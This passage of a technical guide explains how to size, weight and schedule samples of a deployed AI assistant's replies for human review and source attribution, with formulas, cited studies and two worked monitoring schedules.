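#### Unfaithful scores

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct systematic errors in the attribution method. Suppose half of all faults come from misread sources. The method misses two in five of these because the report repeats the misread figure, so the reviewer attributes only 30% of faults to this cause. With 100 faults, her 95% interval runs from 21% to 39%. With 10,000, it runs from 29.1% to 30.9%, so she is very confident in an estimate that is 20 points too low. She would learn more by deleting all copies of the figure together in a few dozen of the cases.

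### Estimating a rate and detecting a change

When the sample is a small part of all traffic, Stevenson's formula for estimating a rate becomes

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a rate of about 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or 865 replies. A reviewer who can't guess the rate can assume 50%, which needs the largest sample, 2,401. Stevenson warns that some software expects the margin as a share of the rate. Two points on a rate of 10% is a relative margin of 20%, so someone who entered 2% instead would get a sample of about 86,000.

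An automatic check can reduce the number of replies that people have to read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) has a language model rate every reply in a large sample and people rate a random part of it, then uses the human ratings to correct the model's. The reduction depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. At an R² of 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 automatic ones are as precise as 200 human ratings. People still have to rate at least a fraction 1 − R² of the original number, however many replies the model rates. At a fault rate of 10%, the check described above would have an R² of only about 0.33. With 8,650 automatic ratings, people would have to read about 600 replies instead of 865.

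Comparing two periods takes more replies, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the reviewer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p̄ for their average, each period needs

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

This comes to about 1,060 replies in each period. With only 200 in each, she would miss the rise about three times in four. Detecting small changes in rare faults takes even more replies. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 trials on each side, though 299 are enough to see a 1% fault once.

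### Replies that share a user or template

The formulas treat each reply as a separate piece of evidence. But if one user asks ten questions about the same badly laid-out report, the assistant may get all ten wrong for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of replies per group, such as a user or a prompt template, and ρ measures how alike the replies in a group are. ρ is 0 if replies in the same group are no more alike than replies from different groups, and 1 if each group's replies are either all faulty or all sound. With ten replies per user and a ρ of 0.1, D is 1.9, so the reviewer needs 1,644 replies to estimate a rate as precisely as 865 independent replies would.

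Large groups reduce the effective sample size much more. In one of Stevenson's examples, surveyors visit 75 households in each village to see whether they still use a donated stove. With a ρ of 0.20, D is 15.8, so 1,000 households would give about as much information as 63 independent ones. When the villages differ in size, D rises to 19.1. An assistant's traffic could be even more uneven if a few users write most of the questions.

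*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that the usual margins of error are too narrow when questions are related, and recommends calculating them from the similarity found within groups of related questions. This method works badly with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, a statistical test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

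A clean sample is also weaker evidence when its replies are similar. If 300 replies come from 30 users and each user's replies are all alike, the sample is equivalent to 30 observations, and the upper limit from the rule of three is 10% instead of 1%. The reviewer can avoid most of this problem by taking at most one reply from each conversation and spreading the sample over many users.

Regenerating an answer doesn't add to the sample either. Kaur discusses a safety test of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. In the published result, four prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. That gives a rate per prompt, but readers can't work out the rate per response because the report doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. A team should therefore state whether it is counting prompts, users or responses.

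### Repeats within one response

A reviewer who runs 256 ablations on one reply gets a more precise explanation of that reply, but her sample is still one reply. She chooses the number of ablations separately, based on how much the scores vary when she reruns the method on the same reply.

Methods that delete random sets of sources give slightly different scores each time they are run. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values for tokens from random combinations, and *llmSHAP* (2025) criticises it as unstable for this reason and proposes versions without the randomness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) measures this variation by running LIME many times on the same input and recording how often each feature ranks among the most important.

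The reviewer can do the same with ten runs on the wrong profit figure:

| Source | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on page 12 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Heading "Results for 2024" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6 of 10 |
| Table row | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 of 10 |

These invented results would support a claim about the sentence, but the reviewer would need more ablations before ranking the heading above the table row. Halving the margin of error generally takes four times as many ablations. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) uses this relationship to plan sampling. It runs a small number of ablations first, measures how uncertain the scores are, and calculates how many more it needs for a chosen margin. If 32 ablations give a score to within 0.4 and the reviewer wants 0.2, she needs about 96 more. The 32 that Cohen-Wang and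 colleagues used are a reasonable start, but replies whose top sources change between runs need more.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues introduced a way to estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the text, in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026). Their method gradually fades out sources in random combinations and uses gradients to predict the effect of removing each one completely. The guarantee holds only if the model responds smoothly enough to the fading. They tested the method on one question with 12 passages, repeated the estimate 128 times, and reported the average and standard deviation, which is a good way to report results from any random method. They note that deleting each passage in turn may be faster when there are only 12.

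Leave-one-out and AttnLRP give the same scores every time, apart from rounding, so the reviewer needs to run them only once.

She also has to decide how many spans of each reply to explain. For a faulty reply, the first wrong token is usually enough. For a sound reply in a random sample, she can pick one factual statement at random. If she explains five statements from each of 200 replies, the statements form 200 groups of five, so the design effect applies to them as well.

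### The cost in model passes

The table compares two methods for explaining one target in every sampled reply. The first uses 32 ablations, and the second uses one forward and one backward pass, as AttnLRP does. The last column is based on a person taking five minutes to read each set of scores.

| Purpose | Replies | Passes with 32 ablations | Passes with a backward-pass method | Hours of reading |
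|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a 1% fault, 95% confidence | 299 | 9,568 | 598 | 25 |
| The same, with a check that catches 60% | 498 | 15,936 | 996 | 42 |
| Estimate a 10% rate to within 2 points | 865 | 27,680 | 1,730 | 72 |
| Detect a rise from 5% to 8% | 2,120 | 67,840 | 4,240 | 177 |
| See a 0.1% fault, 95% confidence | 2,995 | 95,840 | 5,990 | 250 |

The gap narrows when a reply has more statements to explain, because the same 32 ablations can explain all of them, while a backward-pass method needs another backward pass for each. For ten statements, ablation takes 32 passes and a backward-pass method takes 11. Leave-one-out would take far more than either, about 299,000 passes for 299 replies to questions about a 1,000-sentence report.

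Most of these passes are unnecessary if the reviewer can recognise a fault by reading the reply. She can first check all 865 replies against the documents, then run attribution only on the faulty ones. At a fault rate of 10%, about 87 replies need attribution. Running 256 ablations on each takes 22,272 passes, which is fewer than running 32 ablations on every reply in the sample would take. If attribution is needed to identify the fault, as with replies that cite a report but don't use it, she has to run attribution on every reply. She could then screen the replies with a backward-pass method and use deletions to confirm the doubtful cases.

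## Which responses to sample, and when

The sample sizes above apply only if the team picks replies at random. Many replies reach a reviewer because a customer complained, an automatic check failed, or a colleague changed the prompt the day before. These replies are the best material for finding the causes of faults, but she can't use them to estimate the fault rate.

A routine therefore needs two samples. The random sample contains replies drawn with known probabilities, and the team uses it to estimate fault rates and trends. The triggered sample contains flagged replies and gives reviewers enough faults to diagnose.

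To draw a random sample of 50 replies a day, the software can give each reply a random number between 0 and 1 and keep the 50 replies with the smallest numbers. This works even when the day's total isn't known in advance. The software has to draw from all replies, including those a check has already flagged, because otherwise the sample would represent only unflagged replies.

### Why the two streams can't simply be added together

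Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 replies and an automatic check flags 500 of them. Reviewers read 250 of the flagged replies and 190 of the others, choosing at random within each group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies written | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Replies read | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| Faults found | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Estimated faults in all replies | 100 | 100 | 200 |

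The raw fault rate is 52 out of 440, or 11.8%. But reviewers read half of the flagged replies and only one in fifty of the others, so each flagged fault they found stands for 2 faults and each unflagged one stands for 50. Weighting the groups by their share of traffic gives

rate = (500 / 10,000) × (50 / 250) + (9,500 / 10,000) × (2 / 190) = 2%

The raw figure is almost six times too high. It would also rise if reviewers read more flagged replies next month, even if the assistant stayed the same.

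The weighted estimate depends heavily on the two faults found in unflagged replies. One more fault in an unflagged reply would raise it to 2.5%, while one more in a flagged reply would raise it only to 2.02%. Its margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, slightly worse than the 1.3 points from a simple random sample of 440. Reading so many flagged replies did not make the estimate more precise, but it gave the reviewers 52 faults to diagnose, compared with about 9 from a simple random sample.

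If the team cares more about the rate, it can use Neyman allocation, which divides the reading in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation within it, √(p(1 − p)). Here the team would read about 75 flagged replies and 365 others, which would lower the margin to about 1.1 points and find about 19 faults.

The weights also affect how common each cause of faults appears to be. Suppose attribution and deletion tests trace all 50 flagged faults to irrelevant text and both unflagged faults to misread tables. Misread tables then account for 4% of the faults found but an estimated 50% of the faults in all traffic. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the team should read more unflagged replies before deciding which problem to fix first.

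#### How much the choice of sample can change a result

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), an audit published in October, shows this effect in real data. Six language models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer marked replies as making unsupported claims. Crayton measured the scorer's precision, the share of its marks that a second language model confirmed.

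One sample deliberately included many difficult replies, and another represented the models and prompts equally. For replies to a neutral request to reconsider, the scorer's precision was 0.667 in the difficult sample and 0.958 in the representative one. For two other prompts, precision was also higher in the representative sample, at 0.966 compared with 0.633 and 0.794 compared with 0.684. A team that saw only the difficult replies would have concluded that about a third of the scorer's marks were wrong.

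The exact differences are uncertain. The 0.958 comes from 23 correct marks out of 24, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.99, and many of the intervals overlap. The reference labels also came from a language model, so they could be wrong. But the arithmetic behind the effect applies generally, because precision depends on how common faults are in the sample.

Complaints are also a difficult sample to interpret. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, cites a workshop participant's warning that people may ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. Users also can't complain about errors they don't notice, such as a plausible profit figure for the wrong year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam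 and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and how much prohibited content people saw at the image-sharing company Pinterest.

### Cheap scores for every reply, careful review for some

A team can get more from its reviewers by scoring every reply cheaply and having people review only some of them. The two-stage design that Kim proposed in May 2026, whose savings in human ratings the previous section described, combines the two kinds of rating as follows:

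estimated rate = [Σ m + Σ (y − m) / π] / N

Here N is the number of replies, m is the automated score, y is the human verdict, and π is the probability that a reply goes to human review. The first sum covers all N replies, and the second covers only those that people reviewed.

Suppose a quick check marks 120 of 2,000 replies as faulty, or 6%. Reviewers read a random 200, so the sampling probability π is 0.1. The check had marked 12 of these 200, but the reviewers find only 6 faulty, all among those 12. The differences between the reviewers' verdicts and the check's add up to 6 − 12 = −6. Dividing by π gives −60, so the corrected rate is (120 − 60) / 2,000, or 3%.

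The team chose π, so this correction remains valid even if the cheap check is poor, though the estimate will be less precise. Kim assumes that the human verdicts are right. The planned number of reviews depends on a pilot study of how well the cheap scores predict those verdicts. If the pilot overstates how well they do, the team will review too few replies.

The review probability can also vary by type of reply. In one of Kim's examples, a language model rates 500 items of each of two types, predicting human ratings well for one type (R² = 0.8) and badly for the other (R² = 0.3). People then need to rate 33 items of the first type and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Rating 150 and 45 instead would give the same precision but require about twice as many ratings.

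A badly chosen split can therefore be wasteful, but the best split saves little compared with reviewing the same share of each type. Kim found a saving of up to 12.9% when the two R² values were 0.8 and 0.1, and barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3, so a new team can start by reviewing equal shares of each type. Kim's formula assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. Flagged and unflagged replies have very different fault rates, so Neyman allocation is a better guide for them.

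#### Pinterest's daily measurements

Dobi and colleagues give each item its own probability of selection. Their system has run daily for over a year and estimates what share of views went to content that broke a policy. Each item gets a weight,

w = views × (risk score + a small constant)

and the software draws a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −ln(U) / w, and keeps the items with the smallest results. If U is 0.5, an item with a weight of 1 gets 0.69 and one with a weight of 10 gets 0.069, so heavier items are more likely to stay. The estimate then divides each sampled item's contribution by its probability of selection. The small constant ensures that even an item with a risk score of zero has some chance of selection, since no later weighting can make up for items that the software could never pick.

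The risk score determines only which items are examined. A language model labels the sampled items separately, and people check a random sample of its labels. Using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

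Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few unlikely selections then carried very large weights. Pinterest can tolerate uneven weights because it labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. A team that reads 50 replies a day would do better with two or three broad groups.

For an assistant that answers from documents, the low-compute score could come from an automatic check of figures, or from how much a reply's log-probability falls when the team deletes all the retrieved text. The second option takes two model passes per reply. Neither score is conclusive, so reviewers still have to read the selected replies.

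### How long a new fault stays hidden

When a team samples replies daily, the sampling rate it needs depends on how long it can wait to see a new fault. A fault that affects 0.5% of replies appears once in every 200 on average, so a team that reads 50 random replies a day will take about 4 days on average to see it. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the team needs 598 replies, which takes 12 days. The table gives the wait for 95% confidence, rounded up to whole days.

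| Random replies read per day | 5% fault | 1% fault | 0.5% fault | 0.1% fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 50 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

These times assume that the reviewer reads each day's replies that day and recognises the fault. If she reads them once a week, a fault in Monday's sample may go unseen until Friday. If she catches only 60% of cases, the 12 days become 20.

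The number of faulty replies that reach users before the team samples one depends on the share of traffic it reads. If the team reads 50 of 1,000 replies a day, or one in 20, users receive an average of 20 faulty replies by the time one enters the sample. If it reads 50 of 10,000, the average is 200. These averages don't depend on the fault rate, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but also reaches users more slowly. Reading a fixed percentage of replies is a poor way to set the precision of an estimated rate, but it does limit how many users a new fault reaches.

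Seeing a fault once doesn't show that it is new. To check, the reviewer can look for it in older samples or run the same input on the previous version of the assistant. Finding out whether an existing fault has become more common takes much longer. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% requires 1,060 replies per period, and collecting that many at 50 a day would take 22 days.

### Events that call for an extra sample

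The team should draw an extra sample right after a change, because new faults are most likely then and a steady daily sample is slow to reveal them.

| Event | Replies to examine | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A random sample from the new version | The same saved prompts on the old version |
| Changed system prompt | Questions that the changed lines affect, plus some that they shouldn't | Answers with the old prompt |
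| New or rebuilt document source | Replies that used the source | Answers without it |
| New or changed tool | Conversations that called the tool | The tool's result against the figure in the reply |
| Spike in complaints | The complaints, plus random replies to similar questions | Whether the random replies have the same fault |

When a change affects all traffic, a random sample of 299 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1% of replies. A busy service can collect that many within an hour. On a service with little traffic, the team can run a saved set of prompts on the versions before and after the change, and read only the pairs of answers that differ in substance.

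Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. A team with access to log-probabilities can detect this by rescoring a few saved replies every day. If the scores shift by more than the usual rounding differences, the model or its software has changed.

The number of complaints varies by chance, so taking an extra sample in response to them needs a threshold. If an assistant averages four complaints a day and they arrive independently, ten or more in one day should happen by chance only about three times a year. Ten would be a reasonable threshold.

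The reviewer can start diagnosing with 20 faults rather than hundreds. If she picks 20 at random from the faults found after an event, a cause behind 15% of those faults has a 96% chance of appearing at least once. She should keep these cases out of the daily fault rate, or weight them, as with any other triggered sample.

#### When the check changes too

A jump in the automatic fault rate may come from the automatic check rather than the assistant. On 300 matched cases in Crayton's study, the automatic scorer found 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims with one prompt than with another. The reference rater found a difference of only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. If only the automatic check finds a difference after a prompt change, a team should have people read random replies from both versions before accepting it.

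Changing the check's own model or instructions has a similar effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes in prompt wording or choice of model moved the results of language-model labelling by 12 to 85 percentage points. Those tasks concerned business texts, but the remedy of running the old and new checks on the same replies before switching applies here too. Dobi and colleagues do this whenever they update their risk scores.

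Dobi and colleagues also treat sudden increases as suspect, because false positives raise the measured rate of a rare fault. Their alerts compare one seven-day period with another. When an alert fires, the system labels the same items again, and experts review those with the most influence on the estimate. In many policy areas, they attribute daily fluctuations less to sampling error than to labelling decisions and changes in topic, whose effects a larger sample wouldn't remove.

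### Published rates and official guidance

Three companies that sell monitoring software recommend a sampling rate. In *The Tokenomics of Trust*, written for Splunk, Lacey argues for scoring every reply. Sentry's *Sampling Strategies* and Deepchecks' *Set Up Production Monitoring* also recommend rates.

| Guide | Recommended rate | What the rate covers | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacey | 100% | Automatic quality scores | Splunk sells the low-cost scoring models the article recommends |
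| Sentry | 100% of AI agent runs; 20% of other traffic in its sample code | Recording what happened | Sentry sells the service that stores the records |
| Deepchecks | 20% as a starting point for busy applications | Automatic evaluation | Deepchecks sells the evaluation |

These percentages are rates for automatic evaluation or recording, not for human review or attribution. Deepchecks says evaluating 20% of responses costs about 35% as much as evaluating all of them, but its guide doesn't derive the 20% from a fault rate or a margin of error. At a million replies a month, 20% is 200,000 evaluations.

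A 10% random sample has a 90% chance of missing a fault that happens once. If the fault happens ten times, the sample has a 65% chance of catching it at least once, and if it happens 29 times, a 95% chance. Lacey writes that teams check perhaps 10% of traffic and that such a sample will "almost never land on the run that matters", which is nearly right for a disaster that happens once but not for a fault that keeps recurring. Whether a 10% sample is too noisy to show trends, as Lacey also says, depends on the traffic. At 10,000 replies a day, it contains 1,000 replies, enough to measure a 5% fault rate to within 1.4 points every day.

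Checking every reply is most justified where one bad reply could do serious harm and software can block it before the user sees it. Such a check still raises false alarms, and the faults it misses stay hidden unless people also read random replies. Checking every reply automatically can supply the low-compute scores in a two-stage design, but the random sample is still necessary.

Sentry's advice to record every agent run makes sense because a company can't attribute a reply if it didn't save the input. But recording every run conflicts with the earlier advice to store as little private text as possible. One compromise is to keep all inputs for a short time, such as 14 days, so reviewers can look up complaints, and then delete all inputs except those for cases under review.

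#### Rates for explanations

The closest published parallel to a sampling rate for token-level attribution comes from tools that monitor drift in feature attributions, meaning changes in how much weight a model gives to inputs such as income or age. In Google Cloud's tool, customers set the share of predictions to sample and how often to run the check, according to *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*. Sample code in AWS's *Schedule Feature Attribute Drift Monitoring Jobs* runs the check hourly. AWS's tool raises an alert when a measure of agreement between the old and new feature rankings falls below 0.9, according to *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*.

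These settings don't transfer easily to a language model. A credit model uses the same input fields for every applicant, while each prompt contains different words, so a team could compare only broad segments such as the system prompt and the retrieved text. Amazon also closed its monitoring tool to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*.

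Official guidance on monitoring leaves the rate open:

- **European Union:** The text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically", in proportion to the risks. It sets no sampling rate. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for monitoring plans.
- **United States:** Bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and has no prescriptive requirements. The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI.
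- **Singapore:** The central bank issued AI guidelines for financial institutions on 7 October 2026, which take effect a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that institutions must apply them in proportion to risk, and mentions no sampling rate.
- **NIST:** Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They list the right cadence for monitoring, and whether time or events should determine it, among the field's open questions.

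There seems to be no official standard for how often to explain a language model's responses, so a team has to justify its schedule by recording the fault rate it wants to detect, how long it can wait to detect it, and the time it has for reading.

### Two worked schedules

The schedules below are for the two assistants in the earlier examples. The traffic and fault rates are invented. "Low-risk" and "high-risk" are the company's own labels, not legal categories. Both schedules sample at most one reply from each conversation, and are based on an assumed three minutes to check a reply and thirty minutes to diagnose a fault.

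The travel-expenses assistant is the low-risk service, because a wrong answer usually means that someone has to correct a claim. It writes 500 replies a day, and about 5% of them are faulty.

| Task | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read random replies | 60 a week | 59 are enough to see a 5% fault with 95% confidence |
| Run attribution | On faulty replies only, about 3 a week from the random sample | Reviewers can recognise these faults by reading |
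| Read complaints | Up to 5 a week, chosen at random | A cause behind half the complaints has a 97% chance of appearing |
| Compare fault rates | Every quarter | Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% probability takes about 434 replies per period, and a quarter provides 780 |
| Test a new model, prompt or travel policy | 60 saved questions, before release | The same 5% target; reviewers read only the answers that differ |

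This takes about seven hours a week if all five complaints turn out to be faults. On average, about 58 faulty replies reach staff by the time a new fault enters the random sample. The company can accept that when the only consequence of each faulty reply is a claim that has to be corrected.

The annual-report assistant is the high-risk service, because clients use its figures to invest. It writes 10,000 replies a day. As in the earlier table, an automatic check flags 500 of them, 20% of those flagged are faulty, and 2% of all replies are faulty.

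| Task | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check figures automatically | Every reply, before the client sees it | One wrong figure can be expensive, and a sample would probably miss it |
| Read random replies | 100 a day | A 0.5% fault appears within 6 days and a 0.1% fault within 30, both with 95% confidence |
| Read flagged replies | 25 a day, chosen at random | They should yield about 5 faults a day to diagnose |
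| Rescore without the report | The 100 random replies, two passes each | This finds correct replies that barely depend on the report, which reading can't reveal |
| Run full attribution | On about 7 faults a day, with 256 ablations each | About 1,800 passes a day, against 2.56 million for every reply |
| Compare fault rates | Every two weeks | Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% with 80% probability takes about 1,140 replies per period, and two weeks provide 1,400 |
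| Test a new model or prompt | 299 random replies while the new version serves 10% of traffic | This gives a 95% chance of seeing a 1% fault while most clients still have the old version |
| Read complaints | All of them, within a day; ten in a day trigger an extra sample | Errors are costly, and ten would rarely occur by chance if the average is four |
| Retest the attribution method | 100 replies after each model change | A method that worked on the old model may fail on the new one |

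The daily reading and diagnosis take about ten hours, not counting complaints or tests of new versions. If the company can pay for only half the random reading, the wait for a 0.5% fault to appear in the sample doubles to 12 days. The average number of faulty replies that reach clients before one is sampled rises from 100 to 200, unless the automatic check stops them first. After three months, the team should replace the assumed fault rates and reading times with its own measurements and recalculate.
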